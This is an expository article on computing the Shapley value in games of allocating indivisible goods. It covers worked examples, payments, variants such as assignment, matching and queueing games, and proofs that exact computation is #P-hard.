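# Computing and approximating the Shapley value in games of allocating indivisible goods

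## What an allocation game is and what its Shapley value measures

An allocation game models a group that owns indivisible goods in common and wants to divide their value among its members. The goods may be houses, offices, parking spaces, work tasks or jointly written papers. Each good can go to only one member, and members differ in which goods they can use. The model belongs to cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together and how they can share the gains. A prominent rule for dividing the gains is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each member the average amount they add to the group's total value when members join one at a time in random order.

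*An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money* (Moulin, 1992) applies the Shapley value to common goods. The group hands out the goods in the way that produces the most value, and cash payments among the members then bring each of them to exactly their Shapley value. The arithmetic can be done by hand for a few members, but it becomes a serious computing problem for thousands. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) deals with a case of this size, the researchers and publications of Sapienza University of Rome.

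### Agents, goods and worth

The players of the game are *agents*. Each agent can use some of the goods, values each of those goods, and can receive only a limited number of them. In many applications a good has the same value for everyone who can use it, so agents differ only in which goods they can use. An *assignment* gives goods to agents so that nobody exceeds the limit and no good goes to two agents. Some goods may be left over, and some agents may receive nothing. The value of an assignment is the sum of the values that agents put on the goods they receive.

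A *coalition* is any subset of the agents, including the empty set and the whole group. Its *worth*, written v(C) for a coalition C, is the value of the best assignment of goods to its members when they can choose from the entire pool, as if the other agents did not exist. Worth is therefore hypothetical, unlike in the games Shapley first had in mind. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described v(C) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. In an allocation game, an agent who wants a house that a neighbour also wants can't be sure of getting anything, but that agent's worth alone is the full value of the house.

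Finding the worth v(C) of a coalition C is a matching problem on a graph that connects each agent to every good that agent can use. A matching is a set of connections in which no two share an agent or a good. If every agent takes at most one good, v(C) is the value of the best matching between the members of C and the goods. An agent who may take three goods is replaced by three identical copies, which Greco and Scarcello (2012), in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, showed leaves the best value unchanged. The copies serve only to find the matching and do not become players. Lupia and colleagues find the best matching with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of agents, so one coalition's worth can be computed quickly.

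The *marginal contribution* of agent i to a coalition C that does not contain i is v(C with i) minus v(C). It is often smaller than the value of the good that i receives, because i may take a good from another agent, who then gets a less valuable one.

### A four-agent example

Suppose there are four agents and three goods, and each agent can receive at most one good. Good X has value 6, Y has value 4 and Z has value 2. Agent 1 wants only X, agent 2 wants X or Y, agent 3 wants Y or Z, and agent 4 wants only Z.

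| Coalition | Worth | One best assignment |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | X to 1 |
| {2} | 6 | X to 2 |
| {3} | 4 | Y to 3 |
| {4} | 2 | Z to 4 |
| {1,2} | 10 | X to 1, Y to 2 |
| {1,3} | 10 | X to 1, Y to 3 |
| {1,4} | 8 | X to 1, Z to 4 |
| {2,3} | 10 | X to 2, Y to 3 |
| {2,4} | 8 | X to 2, Z to 4 |
| {3,4} | 6 | Y to 3, Z to 4 |
| any three agents | 12 | all three goods find a taker |
| all four | 12 | all three goods find a taker |

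Suppose the agents arrive in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Agent 2 takes X and adds 6. When agent 1 arrives, the best plan gives X to agent 1 and moves agent 2 to Y, which raises the worth from 6 to 10, so agent 1 adds 4. Agent 4 takes Z and adds 2. Agent 3 cannot raise the total and adds 0. In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the agents add 4, 6, 2 and 0 respectively, so agent 2 now adds nothing. Because an agent's contribution depends on who has already arrived, the Shapley value averages it over every order.

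### The Shapley value

With n agents there are n! possible orders of arrival (24 for four agents). Write P for the set of agents who arrive before agent i in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The Shapley value of i is the expected marginal contribution

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\,\big].$$

Many different orders put the same set of people ahead of i. Collecting these turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

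$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} w_c\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big], \qquad w_c = \frac{c!\,(n-1-c)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over every coalition C without agent i, and c is the number of agents in C. The weight w is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. They can arrive in c! different sequences, and the agents after i in (n−1−c)! sequences. For agent 1 and the coalition {2,3}, two orders qualify out of 24 (2, 3, 1, 4 and 3, 2, 1, 4), so the weight is 1/12.

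The weights for each coalition size add up to 1/n. A convenient way to calculate an agent's Shapley value by hand is therefore to average its marginal contributions within each size, then average those results across sizes.

| Agent | Joining nobody | Joining one agent | Joining two agents | Joining three agents | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4, 6, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 23/6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4, 6, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 23/6 |
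| 3 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 17/6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 3/2 |

For agent 1 the four averages are 6, 16/3, 4 and 0, and their mean is 23/6, or about 3.83. No agent adds anything to the other three, because any three agents can already use all the goods. A rule that paid each agent only what the group would lose if that agent left would therefore pay everyone zero and leave 12 undistributed.

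The argument that the Shapley value is fair usually rests on four properties. *Efficiency* means that the values add up to v(N), the worth of the set N of all agents. The successive contributions sum to v(N) in every order, so their averages do too, and here 23/6 + 23/6 + 17/6 + 3/2 = 12. *Symmetry* means that two agents who add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive the same value. Agents 1 and 2 are such a pair, even though agent 2 can also use Y. The *null player* property gives zero to an agent who never adds anything. Agent 4 would be a null player if Z were removed from the pool.

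*Additivity* means that if two games have the same players, and the worth of every coalition in a combined game is the sum of its worths in the two, then each agent's Shapley value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two. A group can therefore divide offices and parking spaces together or in two rounds and get the same values, as long as taking an office does not limit anyone's claim to a parking space. If the agents in the example could each take any number of goods, X, Y and Z would form three separate games. In each game, the first interested agent to arrive would add the good's full value, so the agents who want it would split that value equally. Over the three games, the four agents would get 3, 5, 3 and 1. The limit of one good each prevents this separation, which causes most of the computational difficulty.

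Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties. He counted three of them, because his efficiency condition also takes in null players.

The *Banzhaf value*, a close relative of the Shapley value, is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all coalitions of the other agents with equal weight. In the example, the agents' Banzhaf values are 17/4, 17/4, 13/4 and 7/4. These sum to 13.5, more than the 12 available, so the Banzhaf value does not by itself yield a division.

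### Turning the values into a division

Assigning the goods cannot by itself give every agent their Shapley value. No good is worth 23/6 to agent 1, and with three goods for four agents, at least one agent gets nothing. Moulin's setting therefore allows payments and assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that an agent's well-being is the value of the goods they receive plus the money they receive. The group first picks any assignment with the largest total value. Each agent then receives a payment equal to their Shapley value minus the value of their goods. If the payment is negative, the agent pays that amount.

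| Agent | Good received | Its value | Shapley value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 6 | 23/6 | pays 13/6 |
| 2 | Y | 4 | 23/6 | pays 1/6 |
| 3 | Z | 2 | 17/6 | receives 5/6 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 3/2 | receives 3/2 |

Agents 1 and 2 pay a total of 7/3, and agents 3 and 4 receive the same total. The payments always balance because the values of the allocated goods and the Shapley values both add up to v(N).

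The example has four best assignments, one for each agent who could be left out. If X, Y and Z go to agents 2, 3 and 4 instead, agent 1 holds nothing and receives 23/6 in cash, while the others pay 13/6, 7/6 and 1/2. Everyone ends up as well off as before. Greco and Scarcello proved that this holds in general. They were motivated by the Italian research assessment, in which a university submits a limited number of publications per researcher and formally credits each publication to one author. In their example, two researchers have eight publications, two of them co-authored, and the best submission scores 51. If each researcher's score is the sum of the scores of the publications formally credited to them, the first researcher gets 25 under one best submission and 26 under another. The Shapley value gives both researchers 25.5 whichever of these submissions the university chooses.

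Moulin judged the Shapley value by four requirements, known as individual rationality, resource monotonicity, population solidarity and the stand-alone test. He found little compatibility among the four for rules that always choose a best assignment. But the Shapley value satisfies all of them when every agent regards the goods as close enough substitutes. One of his examples is the case where every agent consumes a single good.

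In the example, each of the four agents arrives first in a quarter of the orders and never adds a negative amount, so each gets at least a quarter of what the whole pool would be worth to that agent alone. In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) list this guarantee, which they call proportionality, among the axioms Moulin established. Adding a good to the pool lowers nobody's value. Without Z, the values would be 11/3, 11/3, 8/3 and 0, and adding Z raises all four. Adding an agent who shares the same pool raises nobody else's value. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would get 13/3, 13/3 and 10/3 without agent 4, and each loses 1/2 when agent 4 joins.

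Moulin's stand-alone test requires that the members of a coalition together get at most the coalition's worth. The usual stability condition in cooperative game theory is the reverse. It requires that every coalition receive *at least* its worth, since otherwise its members would do better on their own. No division of the example could meet that condition, because the worths of the four single agents add up to 18, more than the total to be divided. *Coalitional games induced by matching problems* (Greco, Lupia and Scarcello, 2020) states in its survey of earlier results that allocation games always have a division that meets it. The example contradicts this, since worth is defined the same way there and here. The upper bound holds because allocation games have *decreasing marginals*, meaning that an agent never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The members of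 a coalition therefore add at most as much when others are present as they would alone.

Every group also gets at least the amount by which the total worth would fall if the group left. Agents 1 and 2 together receive 23/3, which is between this lower bound of 6 and their worth of 10.

All of this requires payments between agents. Bei and colleagues study how to divide divisible resources without payments, where the Shapley value can serve only as a benchmark. In their illustration, five research proposals compete for 200,000 dollars, and the best possible split gives each proposal 72.2% of its Shapley value. With indivisible goods and no payments, an agent can get nothing at all, as one agent in the four-agent example must, although its Shapley value is at least 3/2.

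### Why the size of the group matters

The weighted sum runs over all coalitions, and n agents form 2ⁿ of them. With 4 agents there are 16 coalitions, and with 40 there are about 1.1 trillion. At a millisecond per matching problem, computing the worths alone for 40 agents would take about 35 years. Many sums with very many terms have shortcuts, though, so the length of the sum doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes to argue that no shortcut exists.

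An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The Hungarian algorithm does, since doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by roughly eight, but trying all coalitions does not, since each extra agent doubles the work. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It includes every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm, but also many for which nobody knows one, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Almost all researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

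A *#P-hard* problem (pronounced "sharp P") is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting the solutions also shows whether any exist, so a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

Counting matchings can be much harder than finding one. It is easy to decide whether all the goods can be matched to agents, even with a thousand goods. But counting the ways to do so is #P-hard in general, and so is counting the sets of agents that could take all the goods. The three-good example has four such matchings and five such sets (the four trios and the full group).

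The Shapley value depends on a count of this second sort, because an agent who can use any of the goods adds nothing to a coalition exactly when the coalition can already absorb them all. Greco and colleagues used that link to prove that computing the Shapley value of an allocation game is #P-hard even if all goods are worth the same. Unless P = NP, this rules out a fast exact method that works for every instance. It does not rule out fast methods for instances with a simple pattern of interests, or estimates with a known margin of error.

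## Choosing the players and the valuations

Whoever sets up the game has to decide who counts as a player, what each good is worth to each agent, and how many goods an agent may hold. These decisions change the Shapley values. They also affect how hard the values are to compute, because many fast methods rely on properties that hold in only some versions of the game.

### Do the owners of the goods take part?

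Suppose two buyers want the same good, which is worth 10 to either of them. If the good belongs to the group, the buyer who arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Now suppose the good belongs to a seller who has no use for it and joins the game as a third player. A coalition is then worth 10 if it contains the seller and at least one buyer, and 0 otherwise. The seller adds 10 except when arriving first, so the seller's value is 20/3. A buyer adds 10 only when arriving second, after the seller. That happens in one of the six orders, so each buyer's value is 5/3.

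The version with the seller is a small *assignment game*. Shapley and Shubik introduced the model in *The Assignment Game I* as a market for houses, in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. If a buyer values a house at 10 and its owner values it at 4, a sale creates a gain of 6. The price doesn't affect the gain, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. A coalition's worth is the largest total gain its members can create by pairing buyers with sellers, so a coalition of only buyers or only sellers is worth 0.

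Shapley and Shubik studied the *core* of this game, which is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its worth. They proved that the core is never empty and that its divisions correspond exactly to the price lists that balance supply and demand. In the example with two buyers, the only division in the core gives the seller all 10, because the buyers bid the price up until neither gains anything. The Shapley value lies outside the core, since the seller and one buyer together receive 25/3 but could share 10 on their own. It also pays 5/3 to the buyer who does not get the good. Shapley and Shubik noted that the Shapley value usually requires such payments to third parties.

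The core of an assignment game is also much easier to compute than the Shapley value. The core depends only on pairs of one buyer and one seller, so finding it for a large market can take less work than finding the worth of every coalition, while in general the Shapley value has no such shortcut.

A *matching game* drops the division into two sides. Every node of a graph is a player, each edge has a value, and a coalition is worth the total value of the best matching among its members. *The Complexity of Matching Games* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with tennis players who form doubles pairs, with an expected prize for each pair. If there are three players and any two could win 1 together, the three together are still worth only 1, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The core is empty because no division of 1 gives every pair at least 1.

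A player can also control several nodes. Benedek and colleagues describe how countries pool their kidney exchange programmes, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. The players are the countries, each node is a patient with a donor, and a connection means that two patients can swap. The Shapley value sets a target number of transplants for each country, and any shortfall or surplus carries over to the next round as credit rather than being settled with money. In simulations, the Shapley value gave better results than three other ways of setting the targets.

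The owners of the goods should be players if they can withhold them. Moulin studied "unproduced goods", which the agents hold in common, so there is no separate owner to include. A landlord who rents rooms to a group of housemates can be left out if the rent is fixed regardless of who gets which room. A seller who can turn down an offer should be included.

### What are the goods worth, and to whom?

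The four-agent example has *common values*, because each good is worth the same to every agent who can use it. A coalition's worth then depends only on which goods its members receive. Greco and colleagues explain that this is the usual case because the value comes from the good itself, as when a research paper is valued for its quality. They left the case of *personal values*, in which agents value the same good differently, for future work. Greco and Scarcello's model allows personal values. They suggest that an interdisciplinary paper could go to a different panel of experts for each author, and the panels might score it differently.

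In the four-agent example, suppose that X is worth 9 to agent 2 and still worth 6 to agent 1, and that nothing else changes.

| Agent | Shapley value with common values | Shapley value if agent 2 values X at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23/6 | 19/6 |
| 2 | 23/6 | 37/6 |
| 3 | 17/6 | 11/3 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

Agent 2 gets 7/3 out of the extra 3. Agent 1 loses 2/3, because taking X from agent 2 now reduces the group's total value by more. Agents 3 and 4 gain, because agent 2 has less reason to move to Y and displace them. Only one of the four best assignments is still best, and it leaves out agent 1.

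Agents may also value goods as bundles, such as two desks that are useful only side by side. Even a single coalition's worth can then be hard to compute.

Agents may have reasons to misstate the values they report. In the example with two researchers and eight publications, suppose the university splits the score of each submitted paper equally among its co-authors. The first researcher has two papers without a co-author that deserve a 7 each. Greco and Scarcello show that by declaring them worth 9, this researcher gets the university to submit both and raises their own score from 25 to 28, while the university's total falls from 51 to 50. The Shapley value removes this incentive if assessors grade the submitted papers before the university computes the payments. Greco and Scarcello proved that honest reporting is then the best strategy for every researcher, whatever the others report, and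 the rule doesn't need to penalise anyone whose estimate differs from the official grade.

When nobody can check the values, a group may prefer a rule that requires people to reveal less. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022), in *Fair Division with money and prices*, compare three such rules, in which agents bid for goods or for shares that one agent proposes. They judge each rule by the worst-case outcome it guarantees a participant.

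### How many goods may an agent hold?

An agent with *capacity* k may hold up to k goods. The matching problem represents that agent as k identical copies, or *clones*. This is valid because a matching assigns each good to at most one clone.

When both ends of a connection in a matching game have a capacity above one, plain copying fails. If two firms can each sign two contracts but only one with each other, their copies could sign that contract twice. Benedek and colleagues describe a construction that avoids this by replacing each connection with a small tree.

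Treating the clones as players would change the Shapley values. Suppose two goods are worth 6 each to both agents, A and B, and A can hold two goods but B only one. A alone is worth 12, B alone is worth 6, and together they are worth 12.

- With A and B as the players, A adds 12 when first and 6 when second, so A's Shapley value is 9. B adds 6 or 0, so B's value is 3.
- With A's two clones and B as three players, all three are interchangeable and get 4 each. A's clones then have 8 between them, and B has 4.

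A loses 1 when split into clones, because B can then arrive between the two clones and take the second good, whereas a real agent arrives all at once.

Capacities can also make other questions harder. When the owners are players, checking whether a division lies in the core takes polynomial time if nobody can make more than two deals. Benedek and colleagues report that the check is coNP-complete when the limit is three deals, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

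### Why agents add less as rivals arrive

In the four-agent example, agent 1 adds 6 when it arrives first. If agent 2 is already there, agent 2 moves to Y and agent 1 adds 4. If agents 2 and 3 are there, agent 2 moves to Y, agent 3 moves to Z, and agent 1 adds 2. If all three rivals are there, every good is already taken and agent 1 adds 0. Agent 1 could take X each time, but the group gains only the value of the unused good at the end of the chain of moves. That value falls as more rivals arrive and use up the free goods.

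These contributions have decreasing marginals, as they do in every allocation game where the value of an agent's goods is the sum of their separate values. The underlying result goes back to Shapley's 1958 memorandum *Complements and Substitutes in the Optimal Assignment Problem*, about assigning men to machines. Two men or two machines are *substitutes*, meaning neither adds more when the other is present. A man and a machine are *complements*, meaning neither adds less when the other is present.

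The part about substitutes has a short proof. Take a coalition C and two more agents, i and j, who can each hold one good.

1. Draw a best assignment for C together with i and j in red, and a best assignment for C alone in blue.
2. Start at i and follow the lines. A red line leads from i to a good, a blue line leads from that good to the agent who has it in the blue assignment, a red line leads from that agent to another good, and so on until the trail ends.
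3. The trail reaches every agent after i by a blue line. Agent j has no blue line, so the trail never reaches j.
4. Swap the two colours along the trail. The red lines are now an assignment for C with j, and the blue lines are an assignment for C with i.

The swap leaves the total value of all the lines unchanged, so

$$v(C \cup \{i\}) + v(C \cup \{j\}) \;\ge\; v(C \cup \{i,j\}) + v(C).$$

Rearranging the terms shows that i adds at least as much to C as to C ∪ {j}. Adding more agents one at a time extends this result to any coalition containing C. The result also holds for agents with larger capacities, because such an agent adds what its clones would add in turn, and none of those amounts can increase when the coalition grows.

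The proof fails when owners are players. A trail that starts at a buyer reaches the sellers by red lines, so it can end at a seller who has just joined. In that case, the swap no longer separates the two newcomers. In the example with one good worth 10, a buyer adds 0 to the empty coalition and 10 to a coalition containing only the seller.

In a general matching game, two players can be complements in one coalition and substitutes in another. In the example with three tennis players, the first player adds 0 alone and 1 when the second is present, so the two are complements. When the third player is present, the first adds 1 without the second and 0 with the second, so they are substitutes.

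The property can also fail when an agent values goods as a bundle. If agent A will pay 10 for two goods together but nothing for either alone, agent B will pay 6 for the first good, and agent C will pay 6 for the second, then C adds 0 to the value of A alone but 2 to the value of A and B together.

### Rooms, queues and research papers

Greco and Scarcello say the model can be used to allocate houses, parking spaces, work tasks and rooms in a shared house. Their main case, the Italian research assessment, combines common values with a limit of three papers each for most researchers.

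Dividing rooms requires each person's own valuations. Suppose that Ana values the large room at 700 and the small one at 400, Ben values them at 600 and 500, and the rent is 1,000. The best assignment gives Ana the large room and Ben the small one, worth 1,200 in total. The Shapley values are 650 for Ana and 550 for Ben. Subtracting half the rent from each leaves Ana a surplus of 150 and Ben a surplus of 50, so Ana pays 700 − 150 = 550 and Ben pays 500 − 50 = 450.

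In a queue, the goods are the positions. *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems* (Maniquet, 2003) studies people who need a service that only one of them can receive at a time, with compensation for those who wait. Suppose three people each need a machine for an hour, and an hour of waiting costs them 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Serving them in that order is cheapest. The second person's one-hour wait costs 2 and the third person's two-hour wait also costs 2, for a total of 4.

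The Shapley value is easier to compute in this game than in most allocation games, because the order that minimizes the whole group's cost also minimizes each pair's cost. The total cost is therefore the sum of the costs that each pair would have on its own. In the example, the three pairs cost 2, 1 and 1. By additivity, the Shapley value splits each pair's cost equally between its two members, so the three people bear 3/2, 3/2 and 1. The first person doesn't wait and pays 3/2, the second receives 1/2, and the third receives 1. A queue of 40 people has 780 pairs, compared with about 1.1 trillion coalitions.

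In *Cost sharing in a job scheduling problem*, Mishra and Rangarajan (2005) studied jobs of different lengths. The value of a position then depends on which jobs come earlier, so finding the cheapest order is no longer a matching problem. The split into pairs still works, because the cheapest order ranks the jobs by waiting cost per hour of work. *Cooperation in Queues* adds that the cost of serving a group alone is supermodular, which means a person adds at least as much cost to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. This is the same property as decreasing marginals, stated for costs instead of worth.

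### Which methods suit which model

The *treewidth* of a graph measures how far it is from being a tree. An *FPRAS* is a randomized algorithm that reaches any chosen relative error with any chosen probability, in time polynomial in the input size and the inverse of the error.

Greco and Scarcello give an FPRAS for allocation games. Aziz and de Keijzer (2013), in *Shapley Meets Shapley*, give one for matching games and prove that exact computation is #P-hard for these games even when all connections are worth the same. They also point to a fast exact method for any game with only a few types of player, where players of the same type are interchangeable, as long as each coalition's worth is quick to compute. Greco and colleagues show that low treewidth makes exact computation fast for allocation games with common values and for matching games with equally valued connections, but they leave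 open the case of matching games with unequally valued connections.

| Model | Decreasing marginals | Fast exact computation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation game, common values | Yes | Low treewidth, at most two agents interested in each good, or few types of agent | FPRAS |
| Allocation game, personal values | Yes | Few types of agent | FPRAS |
| Queue with a constant waiting cost per hour | Yes | Always, by adding up pairs | Not needed |
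| Assignment or matching game | No | Low treewidth with equal connections, at most two possible partners per player, or few types of player | FPRAS |
| Countries pooling kidney exchanges | No | Few countries, by adding up all coalitions | Sampling |
| Values set on bundles | Not in general | Few agents, if each worth is quick to find | Sampling, if each worth is quick to find |

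## Why exact computation is hard

The Shapley value is hard to compute in allocation games because computing it would also solve counting problems for which nobody expects a fast method. The number of coalitions alone does not explain the difficulty, since the queueing game also has 2ⁿ coalitions and its Shapley value is easy to compute.

### An easy game with just as many coalitions

In an *induced subgraph game*, the players are the nodes of a graph, each edge has a weight, and a coalition is worth the total weight of the edges between its members. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) uses this game to study how hard it is to compute various ways of dividing a total among players. A game with 100 players has about 10³⁰ coalitions, but the Shapley value can be computed without going through them, because each player's value is half the total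 weight of that player's edges.

In any order of arrival, an edge's weight is added to the total when the later of its two endpoints arrives. Each endpoint is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets half of the weight.

Suppose an edge of weight 6 joins agents 1 and 2, an edge of weight 4 joins agents 2 and 3, and an edge of weight 2 joins agents 3 and 4. The Shapley values are 3, 5, 3 and 1. The four-agent example has the same values when every agent can take any number of goods. The group then loses good X only if agents 1 and 2 both leave, and it loses each other good only if both agents joined by that good's edge leave. So when a coalition leaves, the group loses the total weight of the edges inside that coalition. Greco and Scarcello proved that using this loss as the coalition's worth never changes the Shapley values of an allocation game.

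The shortcut works because each edge's contribution depends only on which of its two ends arrives first. But when each agent can receive at most one good, agent 1 can add 6, 4, 2 or 0, depending on which of the other three agents have already arrived.

In the same game, one way of dividing the total can be easy to compute and another hard. Deng and Papadimitriou found that the core of an induced subgraph game is easy to describe if the game is *convex*, meaning that no player adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and intractable otherwise. Drange's *Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* explains why. The Shapley values of a coalition's members add up to its worth plus half the weight of the edges that connect it to outsiders. The core is empty if and only if those edges have a negative total weight for some coalition, and there are exponentially many coalitions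 to check. In matching games, by contrast, finding a division in the core or showing that none exists takes polynomial time, but computing the Shapley value is #P-hard.

### An agent who wants every good

To prove that a problem is #P-hard, one shows that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a counting problem already known to be #P-hard. The second method may run the first many times, on different games, and do ordinary arithmetic with the results.

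Greco and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is hard to compute exactly by starting from the problem of counting the sets of agents that could take all the goods between them. Colbourn, Provan and Vertigan proved in 1995 that this problem is #P-hard. Greco and colleagues express the count as a Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, and then recover that Banzhaf value from Shapley values.

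If every good in the four-agent example has value 1, a coalition's worth is the number of goods its members can use. Suppose a fifth agent joins the game and wants X, Y and Z. Agent 5 adds 0 to a coalition that can already use all three goods, and 1 to any other coalition, because it can take a good that would otherwise go unused.

| Size of coalition | Number of coalitions | Number that can use all three goods | Total that agent 5 adds to them |
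|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All sizes | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Agent 5's Banzhaf value is 11/16, which is enough to calculate that 16 × (1 − 11/16) = 5 coalitions can use all the goods. The same calculation works for any number of agents and goods, so a fast method for computing the Banzhaf value would also give a fast method for counting these coalitions. The Banzhaf value of an allocation game is therefore #P-hard to compute, even with equal values and one good per agent.

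### From the Banzhaf value to the Shapley value

Agent 5's Shapley value is 3/5, because agent 5 adds 1 to every coalition of up to two agents and nothing to larger ones. We cannot recover the count from this value alone, because it is a weighted sum of the five totals in the last column of the table, with weights that depend on coalition size. Finding all five totals takes five equations.

Greco and colleagues get the extra equations by attaching a chain of new agents and goods to the game. The shortest chain adds one good, G, and one agent, agent 6, who wants only G. Agent 5 now wants G as well as X, Y and Z.

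- If agent 5 has not arrived, nobody else wants G. Agent 6 takes it and adds 1.
- If agent 5 has arrived, agent 5 can hold G. When agent 6 takes G, agent 5 has to go back to X, Y and Z. The group gains whatever agent 5 would have added to the others in the original game.

So agent 6 adds 0 only if agent 5 came earlier and the earlier arrivals among agents 1 to 4 can use X, Y and Z by themselves. The next chain has a second new good, H. Agent 6 now wants G or H, and agent 7 wants only H. Agent 7 adds 0 only if agents 5 and 6 came earlier and the earlier arrivals among agents 1 to 4 can use X, Y and Z by themselves.

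With one link in the chain, the last agent's Shapley value is 7/10, and with two links it is 16/21. Let t be the number of trios among agents 1 to 4 that can use all three goods, and let f be 1 if the full group of four can do so and 0 if not. Smaller coalitions have too few members to use three goods. With one link, a given trio and agent 5 are the only ones ahead of agent 6 in 1/30 of the orders, and all five others are ahead of agent 6 in 1/6 of the orders. The corresponding shares with two links are 1/42 and 1/7. The last agent adds 0 in 3/10 of the orders with one link and in 5/21 with two, so

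$$\frac{t}{30} + \frac{f}{6} = \frac{3}{10}, \qquad \frac{t}{42} + \frac{f}{7} = \frac{5}{21}.$$

Multiplying the first equation by 30 and the second by 42 gives t + 5f = 9 and t + 6f = 10, so f = 1 and t = 4. The total is again 5.

For the general case, take an agent i in a game with n agents, and write S with subscript c for the total that i adds over all coalitions of c other agents. If the chain starting at i has k links, the Shapley value of its last agent is

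$$\phi^{(k)} = A_k + \sum_{c=0}^{n-1} \frac{(c+k)!\,(n-1-c)!}{(n+k)!}\, S_c .$$

The term A covers the coalitions that lack agent i or some other agent earlier in the chain. The last agent adds 1 to the value of each, so A has a simple formula. Chains with 1 to n links give n equations for the n unknown totals.

After dividing out common factors, the coefficient of S_c in equation k is (c + k)!. The matrix of these factorials never has a zero determinant, so the equations have a unique solution. For two equations, the coefficients are 1 and 2 in the first and 2 and 6 in the second, so the determinant is 1 × 6 − 2 × 2 = 2.

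The largest game in the construction has only 2n agents. The factorials get long (200! has 375 digits), but their length grows slowly enough that solving the equations takes polynomial time. Adding the n totals and dividing by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives agent i's Banzhaf value. A fast method for the Shapley value would therefore compute Banzhaf values quickly, and with them the number of coalitions that can use all the goods.

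This argument doesn't require goods of different value or agents who can hold several goods, so the problem remains hard without those complications. Computing the worth of a single coalition is also quick here, so the hardness comes entirely from the number of coalitions and how their worths vary.

*Spanning connectivity games* (2009) had already used Shapley values to get Banzhaf values for certain *simple games*, in which every coalition either wins or loses. The results include hardness proofs for games about network flow and about keeping nodes connected. Greco and colleagues note that similar proofs work for other games, as long as one can add a player whose effect on the Banzhaf value is fixed.

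### The earlier proof, for goods of different value

Greco and Scarcello had already proved in 2012 that computing the Shapley value of an allocation game is *#P-complete*, meaning that it is #P-hard and also belongs to the class #P of counting problems. Their construction needs goods worth 2 and 1 and agents who can hold two goods. They start from the problem of counting the *perfect matchings* between two groups of n nodes, which are the ways to pair off all the nodes along the given edges. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this problem is #P-complete.

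The construction has four parts.

1. Each node becomes a good worth 2.
2. Each edge becomes an agent who can hold two goods and who wants the goods at its two ends.
3. There is one extra good, worth 1, which all the edge agents also want.
4. There is one special agent, who wants only the extra good.

If no two edges in a coalition of edge agents share a node, each agent holds the two goods at its ends and can't use another. The extra good is then left over for the special agent, who adds 1 to the coalition's value. If two edges share a node, some edge agent can use the extra good, so the special agent adds 0. The special agent's Shapley value is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers of matchings of each size, and the term for the largest size contains the number of perfect matchings.

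Greco and Scarcello isolate that term by making k copies of every edge agent. Each matching with h edges then occurs k^h times, so the sum resembles a number written in base k. They set k to 9 and recover the terms, citing a lemma by Valiant.

This last step does not work as written. The terms are fractions, and different fractions can have the same sum. For example, 0.9 equals both 0.9 + 9 × 0 and 0 + 9 × 0.1. One can repair the argument by building the game n times, with 1 to n copies of each edge agent, and solving the resulting n linear equations for the numbers of matchings. The hardness result also follows from the 2020 theorem, because games with equal values are a special case.

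The payments are just as hard to compute as the Shapley values, because each agent's payment is its Shapley value minus the known value of the goods it received.

### Matching games

Aziz and de Keijzer proved in 2013 that computing the Shapley value of a matching game is #P-complete even when all connections are worth 1. Their proof also uses chains, but the players pair up with one another instead of taking goods, so it matters whether a chain has an odd or even number of players.

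The proof involves counting, for each size, the sets of players that can pair off with nobody left over. It adds a chain of new players y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on to the original players. Player y₀ can pair with every original player and with y₁. Each later player can pair only with its neighbours in the chain.

- Player y₀ adds 1 to a set of original players if somebody in the set is left without a partner.
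- If y₀ is present, y₁ adds 1 only if the original players pair off completely, since otherwise y₀ is already busy with one of them.
- If y₀ and y₁ are both present, they can pair with each other. Player y₂ adds 1 only if an original player is left over, because y₀ can then switch to that player and free y₁.

The pattern keeps alternating along the chain. Chains ending in y₀ to yₙ give n + 1 equations for the unknown counts. The matrix of factorials in these equations has a determinant equal to the product of the squares of 0!, 1!, …, n!, so it is never zero.

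When connections are worth 1, a player adds 0 or 1. Multiplying the player's Shapley value by n! therefore gives the number of orders in which the player adds 1. Checking a single order takes polynomial time, so counting these orders is a problem in #P.

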